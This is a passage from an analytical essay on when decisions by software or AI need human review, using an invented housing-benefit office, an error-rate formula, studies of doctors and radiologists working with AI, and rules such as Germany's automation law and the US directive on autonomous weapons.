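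It makes sense to weigh the probability of harm, which the EU list largely ignores, but an organisation often has to estimate it before the system has handled real cases. The organisation also has to decide whether the probability refers to a single decision or to all the decisions made over a period. The invented fault in income matching affects only one refusal in a hundred, but it is almost certain to harm someone this month.

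Kandikatla and Radeljić also match oversight to risk, and one of their examples does so case by case. In a clinical trial, software processes most reports of non-serious side effects on its own and refers a report to a person when it rates the seriousness or cause as uncertain. Reviewers then don't have to treat every minor complaint, such as a headache, as urgent. This works only if the software's uncertainty ratings are reliable, because a serious reaction that it labels as minor with high confidence never reaches a reviewer. Where software sorts cases by risk, the sorting step therefore needs a risk grade at least as high as that of the most serious case it could misclassify.

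US federal agencies use a single category, "high-impact AI", which the White House Office of Management and Budget defined in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide for human oversight, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

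This threshold covers software that only advises, much as the SCHUFA ruling does in Europe. The phrase "principal basis" is its weak point, because an agency could argue that a fraud score is one input among several, even if the score determines which claimants wait two months for their money. The category also has no levels, so it gives little help in deciding whether a person should approve every case or just monitor the totals. It binds only federal agencies, so a city's benefit office would need another standard.

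### Letting machines grant and people refuse

All these schemes tend to give a single grade to a system whose decisions may differ greatly in their consequences. One-way automation addresses this by letting software make favourable decisions by itself but requiring a person to make unfavourable ones. The reasoning is that the public can absorb the cost of a wrongly granted benefit more easily than a household can absorb a wrongful refusal, which can lead to the loss of its home.

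Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the country's immigration department, cautiously automates part of the decision on visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India and extended the method to all other countries in January 2022. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the models sort incoming files and automatically approve the eligibility part of certain straightforward applications. Officers make every final decision, and the system never refuses an application or recommends refusing one, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). A similar tool handles requests from visitors already in Canada, but an officer still checks whether the person remains admissible (IRCC, 2022).

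Critics doubt that the separation is so clean. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that found that automated triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, and that almost no one outside the department can see how. This could plausibly happen if officers can tell which files the model didn't pass and read those with more suspicion. The effect could exist even if, as the department says, the system never recommends refusal.

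The benefit office would have the same problem. It could delete the word "refuse" from the caseworker's screen, but the software would still pay 7,000 claims and send the other 3,000 to a person, so every caseworker would know why a file had arrived. Mixing in some claims that the software would have paid might make the reason less obvious, but it would take staff time and delay payment to those claimants.

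One-way automation can be unfair even if the sorting doesn't influence any officer. Applicants with ordinary histories get quick answers, while people with irregular work, several addresses or foreign documents wait for a human reviewer. The delay may be a nuisance for a tourist, but it can cause a tenant much of the harm that a refusal would.

Wrong grants can also hurt the people who receive them, as when an overlooked second job leads to an overpayment that the claimant must repay. An office that automates approvals should therefore also decide who pays for the software's mistakes, for instance by writing off debts from overpayments that claimants could not reasonably have noticed. Partial grants need similar care, because software that approves £300 a month for someone entitled to £500 (invented amounts) has in effect refused £200, and a rule that checks only for the word "approved" would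 miss that refusal.

Which outcome is safer to automate depends on the decision. Mistakenly granting a firearms licence may be far more dangerous than mistakenly refusing one, so it would make more sense to require a person to approve each grant. A designer should work out which error is worse and harder to undo before deciding which outcome the software may give on its own.

### A provisional grade for each step

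The table below applies Canada's four levels to the invented benefit office, judging each step by its consequences instead of scoring the project as a whole. Refusal is at Level III, assuming a claimant can get either an appeal decision or an interim payment before losing their home. Otherwise it belongs at Level IV. Testing may show that human review of a step adds little or needs a different design, and some decisions may belong with people on principle, whatever their level.

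| Step | What a wrong result can do | Provisional level | Who may settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Delays payment, though the claimant can fix it quickly if told what is missing | I with prompt notice, otherwise II | Software, with a person looking at any claim that stays incomplete past a set date |
| Income matching | Produces a false refusal or a false debt, and repeats the error in similar claims | III | Software may calculate, but a person must check the deposits before the figure counts against a claimant |
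| Fraud flag | Stops the rent money without a decision that the claimant can appeal | III | Software may flag, but a person decides whether to hold payment |
| Approval | Wastes public money, underpays the claimant or creates a later debt | II | Software for awards at the full amount claimed, and a person for anything less |
| Refusal | Leaves rent unpaid and may lead to eviction | III, or IV without a timely remedy | A person |
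| Recovery of overpayments | Cuts a poor household's income for months, often over an old mistake that is hard to contest | III | A person, before deductions begin |

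## Working out whether human review reduces error

Under the provisional grades, refusals of housing benefit need a human decision-maker. This protects claimants only if the office makes fewer harmful mistakes with caseworkers than the software would make alone. Reviewers correct some of the software's errors, but they also overturn some correct results. A short calculation shows which effect is larger.

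### When review helps

The calculation needs three rates. Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch and put right, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. After review, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers missed, e(1 − d), plus the ones they created, (1 − e)f:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

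Without review, the error rate is e. Review therefore lowers it only if reviewers correct more errors than they create, that is, if ed > (1 − e)f.

Suppose that 5 percent of the benefit office's 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong (all the rates for the office are invented). That makes 150 wrongful refusals a month. Caseworkers catch 40 percent of them, so 60 households get the money they are owed and 90 are still wrongly refused. But the caseworkers also overturn 3 percent of the 2,850 correct refusals, which creates about 86 new errors. The office ends up with about 176 errors a month, compared with 150 if nobody had reviewed the refusals.

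| Software's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Final error rate | Does review reduce error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% | No |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Yes |
| 15% | 40% | 3% | 11.55% | Yes |

With software that is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers who catch 40 percent of its errors, the break-even value of f is about 2.1 percent. To reduce errors, caseworkers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. When the software is wrong 15 percent of the time, a ratio of about six is enough. The same caseworkers can therefore improve the results of poor software and worsen those of good software. Michigan's MIDAS was wrong in 93 percent of its unreviewed accusations. With software that poor, a reviewer who caught only 8 percent of the errors would reduce the error rate even while overturning every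 correct accusation. An office that upgrades its software should redo the calculation, because reviewers must be better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones when the software makes fewer errors.

If a caseworker approves everything, d and f are both zero and the error rate stays at 5 percent. So automation bias can make review useless without making the results less accurate. If a manager responds by telling caseworkers to overturn more refusals, both d and f will probably rise, and the office could end up worse off than when they approved everything.

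Human review passes the test exactly when more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right. An office can estimate this share by having someone else recheck a sample of overrides. However, the formula assumes only two possible results. A caseworker who replaces one wrong income figure with another has noticed the error but not corrected it, so d shouldn't include that case.

### Counting harm, delay and staff time

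The formula counts every error equally, but reviewing refusals replaces one kind of error with another. In the example, review prevents 60 wrongful refusals but adds about 86 wrongful grants. Review is worthwhile despite the higher error count if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Because a wrongful refusal can lead to eviction, most people would probably put the ratio well above that, even allowing for wrongful grants that later become debts.

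The weights are reversed if caseworkers review the 7,000 approvals. Each correct approval they overturn becomes a wrongful refusal, so even if f is small, their review could do more harm than the overpayments it prevents.

Review also takes time. If each of the 3,000 reviews takes 20 minutes (again invented), the office spends 1,000 hours a month, or nearly 17 hours for each household it rescues. That may be good value compared with an eviction, but the office should also consider what else those hours could buy, such as a faster appeal service. Delay matters as well. The 90 households that caseworkers still refuse wrongly get their letters later than they would have from the software, and so have less time to appeal before the landlord acts. Including these costs, review is justified if

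ed × (harm of a wrongful refusal) > (1 − e)f × (harm of a wrongful grant) + (cost of reviewing one case)

The office can estimate the staff cost from its payroll, but d and f depend on how people behave when software advises them.

### What happens when people and software decide together

The largest body of evidence predates today's AI models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large gain. It did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small loss.

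Both results are true of the same experiments, so a supplier can accurately advertise that its software makes staff more accurate, even though the staff make the software's decisions less accurate. An office can decide whether to buy the software by comparing staff who use it with staff working alone. To decide whether to keep the human reviewer, it has to compare staff who use the software with the software alone.

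The average also combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns, using the same interface and software that was 73 percent accurate at each task. People alone were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination reached 69 percent, which was below the software alone. People alone were 81 percent accurate at identifying birds, and the combination reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software. This is a hypothesis, but it points to an inexpensive check before launch. The benefit office can measure how accurately caseworkers decide old claims without any recommendation.

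Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its output, made no significant difference on average. But results varied so much between experiments that the overall average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of the result in any particular office. Many participants were students or online workers with no professional experience of the task.

Participants also had little chance to learn. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recoded the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 in those conditions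 and −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI explained its output. The score was 0.30 when explanations came with feedback, though this was again uncertain, and there was a clear loss of 0.31 when they came without it. This is plausibly because an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right, and people can discount bad explanations only after seeing how they turn out. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could be due to something else about the studies that provided it.

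Useful feedback is hard to get in a benefit office. A caseworker learns about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and may never hear about a wrongful grant. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that slow or noisy feedback makes learning harder. An office that wants its reviewers to improve would have to create feedback, for instance by giving them closed cases with known answers.

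### How radiologists misjudge AI advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report a more detailed experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They judged the assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

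The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, and participants moved their estimates towards its predictions when they saw them. Yet the predictions did not make participants more accurate on average, because they improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average deviation from the expert standard by 4 percent.

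Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists weighted their own judgment almost correctly but gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about a quarter of the correct amount in the model that best fitted their answers. This mistake, the opposite of automation bias, would by itself only have reduced the benefit of the advice. Radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray, and this caused the harm. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then sees the AI give a 40 percent chance of disease may count the shadow twice. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

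Given these habits, the best arrangement in their calculations rarely showed radiologists the AI's prediction. The AI would decide some cases alone, and radiologists would decide others without seeing its output. The share involving radiologists depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than about $100, the AI would read almost every case. If a miss was costly enough, radiologists would take part in 51 percent of cases. The algorithm dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, so radiologists might behave differently with a modern system that can discuss the image.

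Radiologists' responses to AI may also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic errors. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so d and f must have differed greatly between reviewers.

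### Doctors, AI and both together

The results of recent medical studies mostly match what the earlier meta-analysis would predict for strong AI. The orthopaedic figures below come from *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), and the others from a review of published trials in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
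|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in six written cases (50 doctors, GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions in five written cases (92 doctors, GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing likely diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases (20 doctors, PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Orthopaedic diagnosis (81 doctors, OrthoPilot) | 52.5–60.9% | 65.0–68.0% | 76.4% |

In every row, doctors did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The gap between doctors with AI and the AI alone is tiny for treatment decisions and large for diagnosis. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, so the gap may be wider now.

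In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), dermatologists answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers (51 percent of their errors) and abandon 23 right ones (about 4 percent of their correct answers). Here the AI checks the person, the reverse of the benefit office, but the same formula applies. Because the doctors were initially wrong 29 percent of the time, the corrections far outnumbered the new errors. If they had been wrong only 5 percent of the time, advice that fixed and introduced errors at the same rates would have made them less accurate.

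Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors use evidence of this kind to argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replies that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room run by a language model. The association also has an interest, because it represents doctors, and patients' preferences don't show whether doctors or AI make fewer mistakes.

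A stronger objection, which Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. The doctor and the AI read the same text, so the doctor loses the advantage of seeing the patient. The radiologists' gain from clinical history suggests this advantage is real. The *JAMA* argument is therefore fairly convincing for tasks where everything relevant is in the file, and much less so where the person can get information that the software lacks.

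Whether human review helps also depends on the type of work. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* is a small study of end-of-life care in which healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written by doctors, by AI, and by doctors revising the AI's drafts. An estimated 85 percent of the revised drafts earned a high score, compared with 65 percent for doctors alone and 53 percent for AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combinations of humans and AI did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options. In the benefit office, a caseworker may be more reliable at improving the software's refusal letter than at improving the decision to refuse.

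### Letting AI decide how much human attention a case gets

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

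*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers aimed only to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20 percent higher, and they did.

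Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI screening caught more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

This is much stronger evidence than a set of written cases, because it comes from real patients who were followed for long enough to reveal missed cancers. At least one radiologist read every scan, so it doesn't support removing radiologists altogether. It also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the image. But it shows that an organisation can cut human work substantially without losing accuracy if it chooses carefully where to cut.

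The benefit office could borrow the design without letting software refuse anyone. One caseworker would check each recommended refusal, and a second would also check those involving disputed income or a high risk of eviction, ideally without seeing the first's decision. Another breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept its readers independent in a similar way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and that a high AI score could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

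### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Deferral goes further than the Swedish trial by letting the software decide the cases it is confident about and hand the rest to people. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI in businesses, describes a trade-off in which a system that decides fewer cases itself should make fewer errors among them.

The error formula shows why it is appealing to review only the cases the software is unsure about. Suppose the office's software marks 600 of its 3,000 recommended refusals as uncertain, and 15 percent of those are wrong. Of the other 2,400, only 2.5 percent are wrong, so the overall error rate is still 5 percent. Caseworkers with the same skills as before, who catch 40 percent of errors and overturn 3 percent of correct refusals, would reduce the errors in the uncertain group from 90 to about 69. If they also reviewed the confident group,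 errors there would rise from 60 to about 106. Reviewing only the uncertain cases therefore gives an overall error rate of 4.3 percent, compared with 5 percent for no review and 5.85 percent for reviewing everything.

Weighting errors by harm can change this result. Among the confident refusals, caseworkers would reverse wrongful refusals for 24 households but wrongly grant about 70 claims. Leaving aside staff costs, the office should still review all of these refusals if it considers a wrongful refusal at least three times as harmful as a wrongful grant. If it considers a wrongful refusal only twice as harmful, deferral is the better choice.

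In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and deferred the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is another reason to automate those cases.

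Telling reviewers that an AI has deferred a case to them can affect how well they judge it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when they were told that an AI had declined to answer than when they had no AI at all. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that there was nothing to find. Designers should therefore test reviewers on deferred cases, because their accuracy on these may differ from their usual accuracy.

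### When the software is confidently wrong

Deferral depends on the software being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 600 deferred refusals would be a random sample with the same 5 percent error rate as the rest. Review would then raise the overall error rate slightly, to about 5.2 percent, and 120 of the 150 wrongful refusals would go out without human review.

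*SciPredict* (2026) asked capable language models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models often expressed high confidence in wrong predictions, and their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts' ratings of confidence and difficulty did track accuracy, both their own and the models'. Where that holds, people may be better than the software at choosing which cases need human review.

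Software can be confident and wrong, as with the claimant whose sister lent her money. Her three similar deposits at regular intervals look very much like wages, so the software would classify them as wages with high confidence. It would then refuse her claim without sending it to a person, even though it would defer a claim with a smudged payslip. The office could catch some of these errors with rules based on the facts of a claim, such as sending a claim to a person whenever a single classification makes the difference between payment and refusal, however confident the software is.

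*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine probability estimates from two parties whose estimates are both accurate on average. It proves that any fixed rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party. One party can safely overrule the other only in "obvious" cases, where it is certain rather than just highly confident. The theorem assumes that nothing is known about how the two parties' errors relate, so an office that has tested its software and caseworkers on the same claims can do better.

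### When people and software make the same mistakes

Review works best when people and software make mistakes on different cases, so a caseworker's general accuracy is a poor guide to d, the share of the software's errors that they catch. A caseworker who decides 95 percent of claims correctly might still catch almost none of these errors if the same documents mislead both the caseworker and the software.

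People and AI can make many of the same errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers could have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Choosing between them based on confidence added 0.4 points. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasts also tended to err in the same direction. Instructing the models to reason differently from people, or to use other information, did not reliably fix this.

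Mammograms show a similar overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian screening data to compare the version of the software from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The upgrade improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

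Seeing the AI's answer can make the overlap worse. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the forms of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An office that measured only its caseworkers' accuracy would record this as an improvement, although they had become worse at correcting the AI's errors, which was their job. The office needs to measure d separately, for example through trials that plant errors in AI advice.

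Adding reviewers won't help much if they all read the same file. A second caseworker would probably also mistake the three deposits for wages. A caseworker who phones the claimant and asks where the money came from is much more likely to catch the error.

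## Decisions reserved for people however accurate the machine

Suppose the benefit office buys better software, and a trial shows that its caseworkers are wrong more often than right when they override it. Human review would then add errors, so accuracy would be no reason to keep it. People who still want an official to decide usually give one of four other reasons: someone must answer for the result, the law leaves the choice to an official, the office owes the claimant a hearing, or the act is one that people should never hand to a machine.

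Acting on these reasons does harm if people decide worse than the machine. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City arrest records to simulate an algorithm that chose whom to release before trial. The algorithm could have cut missed court appearances, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or it could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more missed appearances. A simulation can't show what would happen in a real court. But if the estimate is even half right, leaving bail to judges for reasons other than accuracy puts thousands more people in jail.

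### Answering for a decision

Nobody can discipline software for wrongly refusing a claim. The programmer can say that they never decided the case, and the manager can say that they never saw it. If an official makes the decision, the claimant can name the person responsible, and a manager or a court can demand an explanation.

The usual reply is that organisations can be held responsible for what their machines do. A lift company pays compensation when its lift falls, so accountability doesn't require a human operator in each lift. Similarly, a law could make the benefit office compensate every claimant its software wrongly refuses, which might help a household more than knowing which official was responsible.

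A human signature may also add no accountability. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figures are right, few of the doctors could have explained the rejections they signed.

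Accountability is therefore a good reason to put a named official in charge of the system, with the power to suspend it and the duty to defend its error rate. Requiring a signature on each refusal may only move the blame to someone with little control, so accountability is a poor reason to require one. The exception is a case that requires a choice between several acceptable outcomes, because the person who answers for that choice should be the one who makes it.

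### Where the law leaves a choice

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) means the law allows several outcomes and the official picks one. A margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) means the official applies a vague standard, such as whether a candidate suits a post, and the courts review the answer only in part.

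The German rule matters here because it separates decisions by whether they have a right answer. An office can count the software's errors when the law sets an income limit, because each claim then has a right answer. But if the law says that the office "may" write off a debt in cases of hardship, there is no right answer to check the software against. Engineers could train software on past write-offs, but its accuracy would then measure how well it predicts officials' past decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

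A serious objection to discretion is that two families in the same position may get different answers depending on which official handles their file, while software would at least treat them alike. The German rule allows for this objection, because the legislature can replace "may" with fixed conditions and then permit automation. But the legislature has to do so in a public text that people can debate, whereas an office that automates a discretionary decision makes much the same change inside a model, where few people will notice. That seems a good reason for the rule, even if officials often use their discretion badly.

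The rule gives claimants only limited protection, however. Whether three deposits from a sister count as income may be a hard question, but it isn't a discretionary one, so the general rule would let authorized software decide it without a person, even if the software got it wrong. German housing benefit falls under a separate provision in the social code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The provision also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated procedure would miss, so an authority would break the rule if it ignored a note on the form saying "loan from my sister."

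### A hearing and reasons

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, partly because many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. The decision-maker also had to give reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the recipient's interest, and the errors that extra procedure would prevent, against the cost to the government.

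The courts treat a hearing partly as a way of getting the answer right, and an accurate machine weakens that reason for holding one. Defenders of hearings also argue that someone about to lose their rent money should be able to put their case to a person whose mind they could change.

Reserving these decisions for people is harder to defend than it was in 1970, because a language model can now take a claimant's account at any hour and in most languages, follow up with questions, revise the result and give reasons for it. An official may have decided before the claimant sits down. The model's stated reasons may not match how it reached the result, but the same is true of people. Unlike a model, an official has the standing to tell a manager that a rule is producing results the office shouldn't defend. Some claimants will also care that a person heard them, while others would prefer a correct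 answer sooner.

Because the hearing is for the claimant's benefit, the claimant should be able to decline it. The office could offer each person a conversation with an official before a refusal takes effect. If all 3,000 accepted and each call lasted ten minutes (an invented figure), the calls would take 500 staff hours a month. The office shouldn't assume that people who don't reply have declined, since those who are ill or losing their homes may not open their post.

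### Doctors and judges

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional, not an insurer's software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 similarly requires a medical director to review each denial on these grounds and use independent judgment.

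The case for these laws combines several of the reasons above. "Medically necessary" is a vague standard, much like the standards that give German officials a margin of judgment. The insurer saves money by denying care, while a clinician has a professional licence to lose. The laws also seem to do patients little harm, because California's doesn't stop software from approving treatment. Even if the software were better than the doctors, the main harm to patients would be slower answers and higher premiums.

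The weak point is enforcement. Cigna's denials already carried doctors' signatures, and although SB 1120 lists what the clinician must consider, it sets no minimum review time. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to the health plans that many large US employers fund themselves.

Courts have similar limits. Under French data protection law, judges assessing someone's behaviour may not base their decision on automated processing designed to evaluate that person's personality. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges see a computer-generated risk score but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The preamble to the EU's AI Act accepts AI tools that support judges, as long as a person makes the final decision.

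A judge exercises discretion, hears the defendant and answers to a higher court, so the first three reasons all apply. The bail simulation still counts against reserving the decision for judges, because a defendant jailed needlessly gains little from a person having made the decision. One-way automation could prevent some of this needless detention. Software would release low-risk defendants, and only a judge could detain anyone. As with Canadian visas, judges might become more suspicious of defendants the software had not released, so a court would have to check whether those defendants were detained more often than before.

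### Acts that no machine should perform

The fourth reason applies most clearly to killing. On this view, anyone who takes a life must recognise the target as a human being and bear the moral weight of the choice, and software can do neither, however well it matches people to a target profile. US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

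The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines, which feel no fear or anger, could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers. Suppose that in a series of operations soldiers would wrongly kill 15 civilians and machines would kill 10 (invented numbers). Insisting on soldiers would then lead to five more deaths, and the families of the dead might not be comforted to know that a person had decided. Modern soldiers also often fire at a symbol on a screen, without recognising anyone.

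Arkin's argument is strong if the number of operations stays the same, but it may not. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes killing easier, and so makes going to war easier. If machines doubled the number of operations in the example, they would kill 20 civilians instead of 15. Nobody has good data on either effect. The objection to delegation is also much weaker when the target is an incoming missile than when software selects a person.

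### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a person to approve each target. Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets that an operator has selected.

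The word "judgment" doesn't specify when someone must exercise it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The commander has used judgment in choosing the type of target, the area and the time, but nobody approves the individual strikes. That might be enough in an empty desert, but probably not in a town, where a tank could be parked beside a clinic. Supporters of the formula value this flexibility, but because of it, an outsider can rarely show that a commander has breached the formula.

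The directive's procedures are more specific than its formula. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review.

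The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks. The defensive exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people. This is the closest the directive comes to treating the killing of people as a special case, but an object can have people inside, as did the friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003.

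Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Breaking Defense, a military news site, interviewed advocates and experts and found that the 2023 revision clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits on development. A congressional watchdog also reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

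The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the US wording with British defence doctrine, which refers to "meaningful human control", and with NATO's principles, which call for judgment, care and clear human responsibility. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, whereas "control" suggests being able to affect what happens afterwards. British doctrine qualifies this by asking for human involvement that suits the context.

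### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December no revised version appears to be public, although the department could have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy, but it may have been replaced.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also keeps commanders accountable and requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This describes a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene, so a revised directive could meet the definition without requiring anyone to approve a strike.

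Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, warning that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also raised a less familiar risk, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that a host country closes its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the existing text can adapt to new technology and that the military will want weapons that work reliably.

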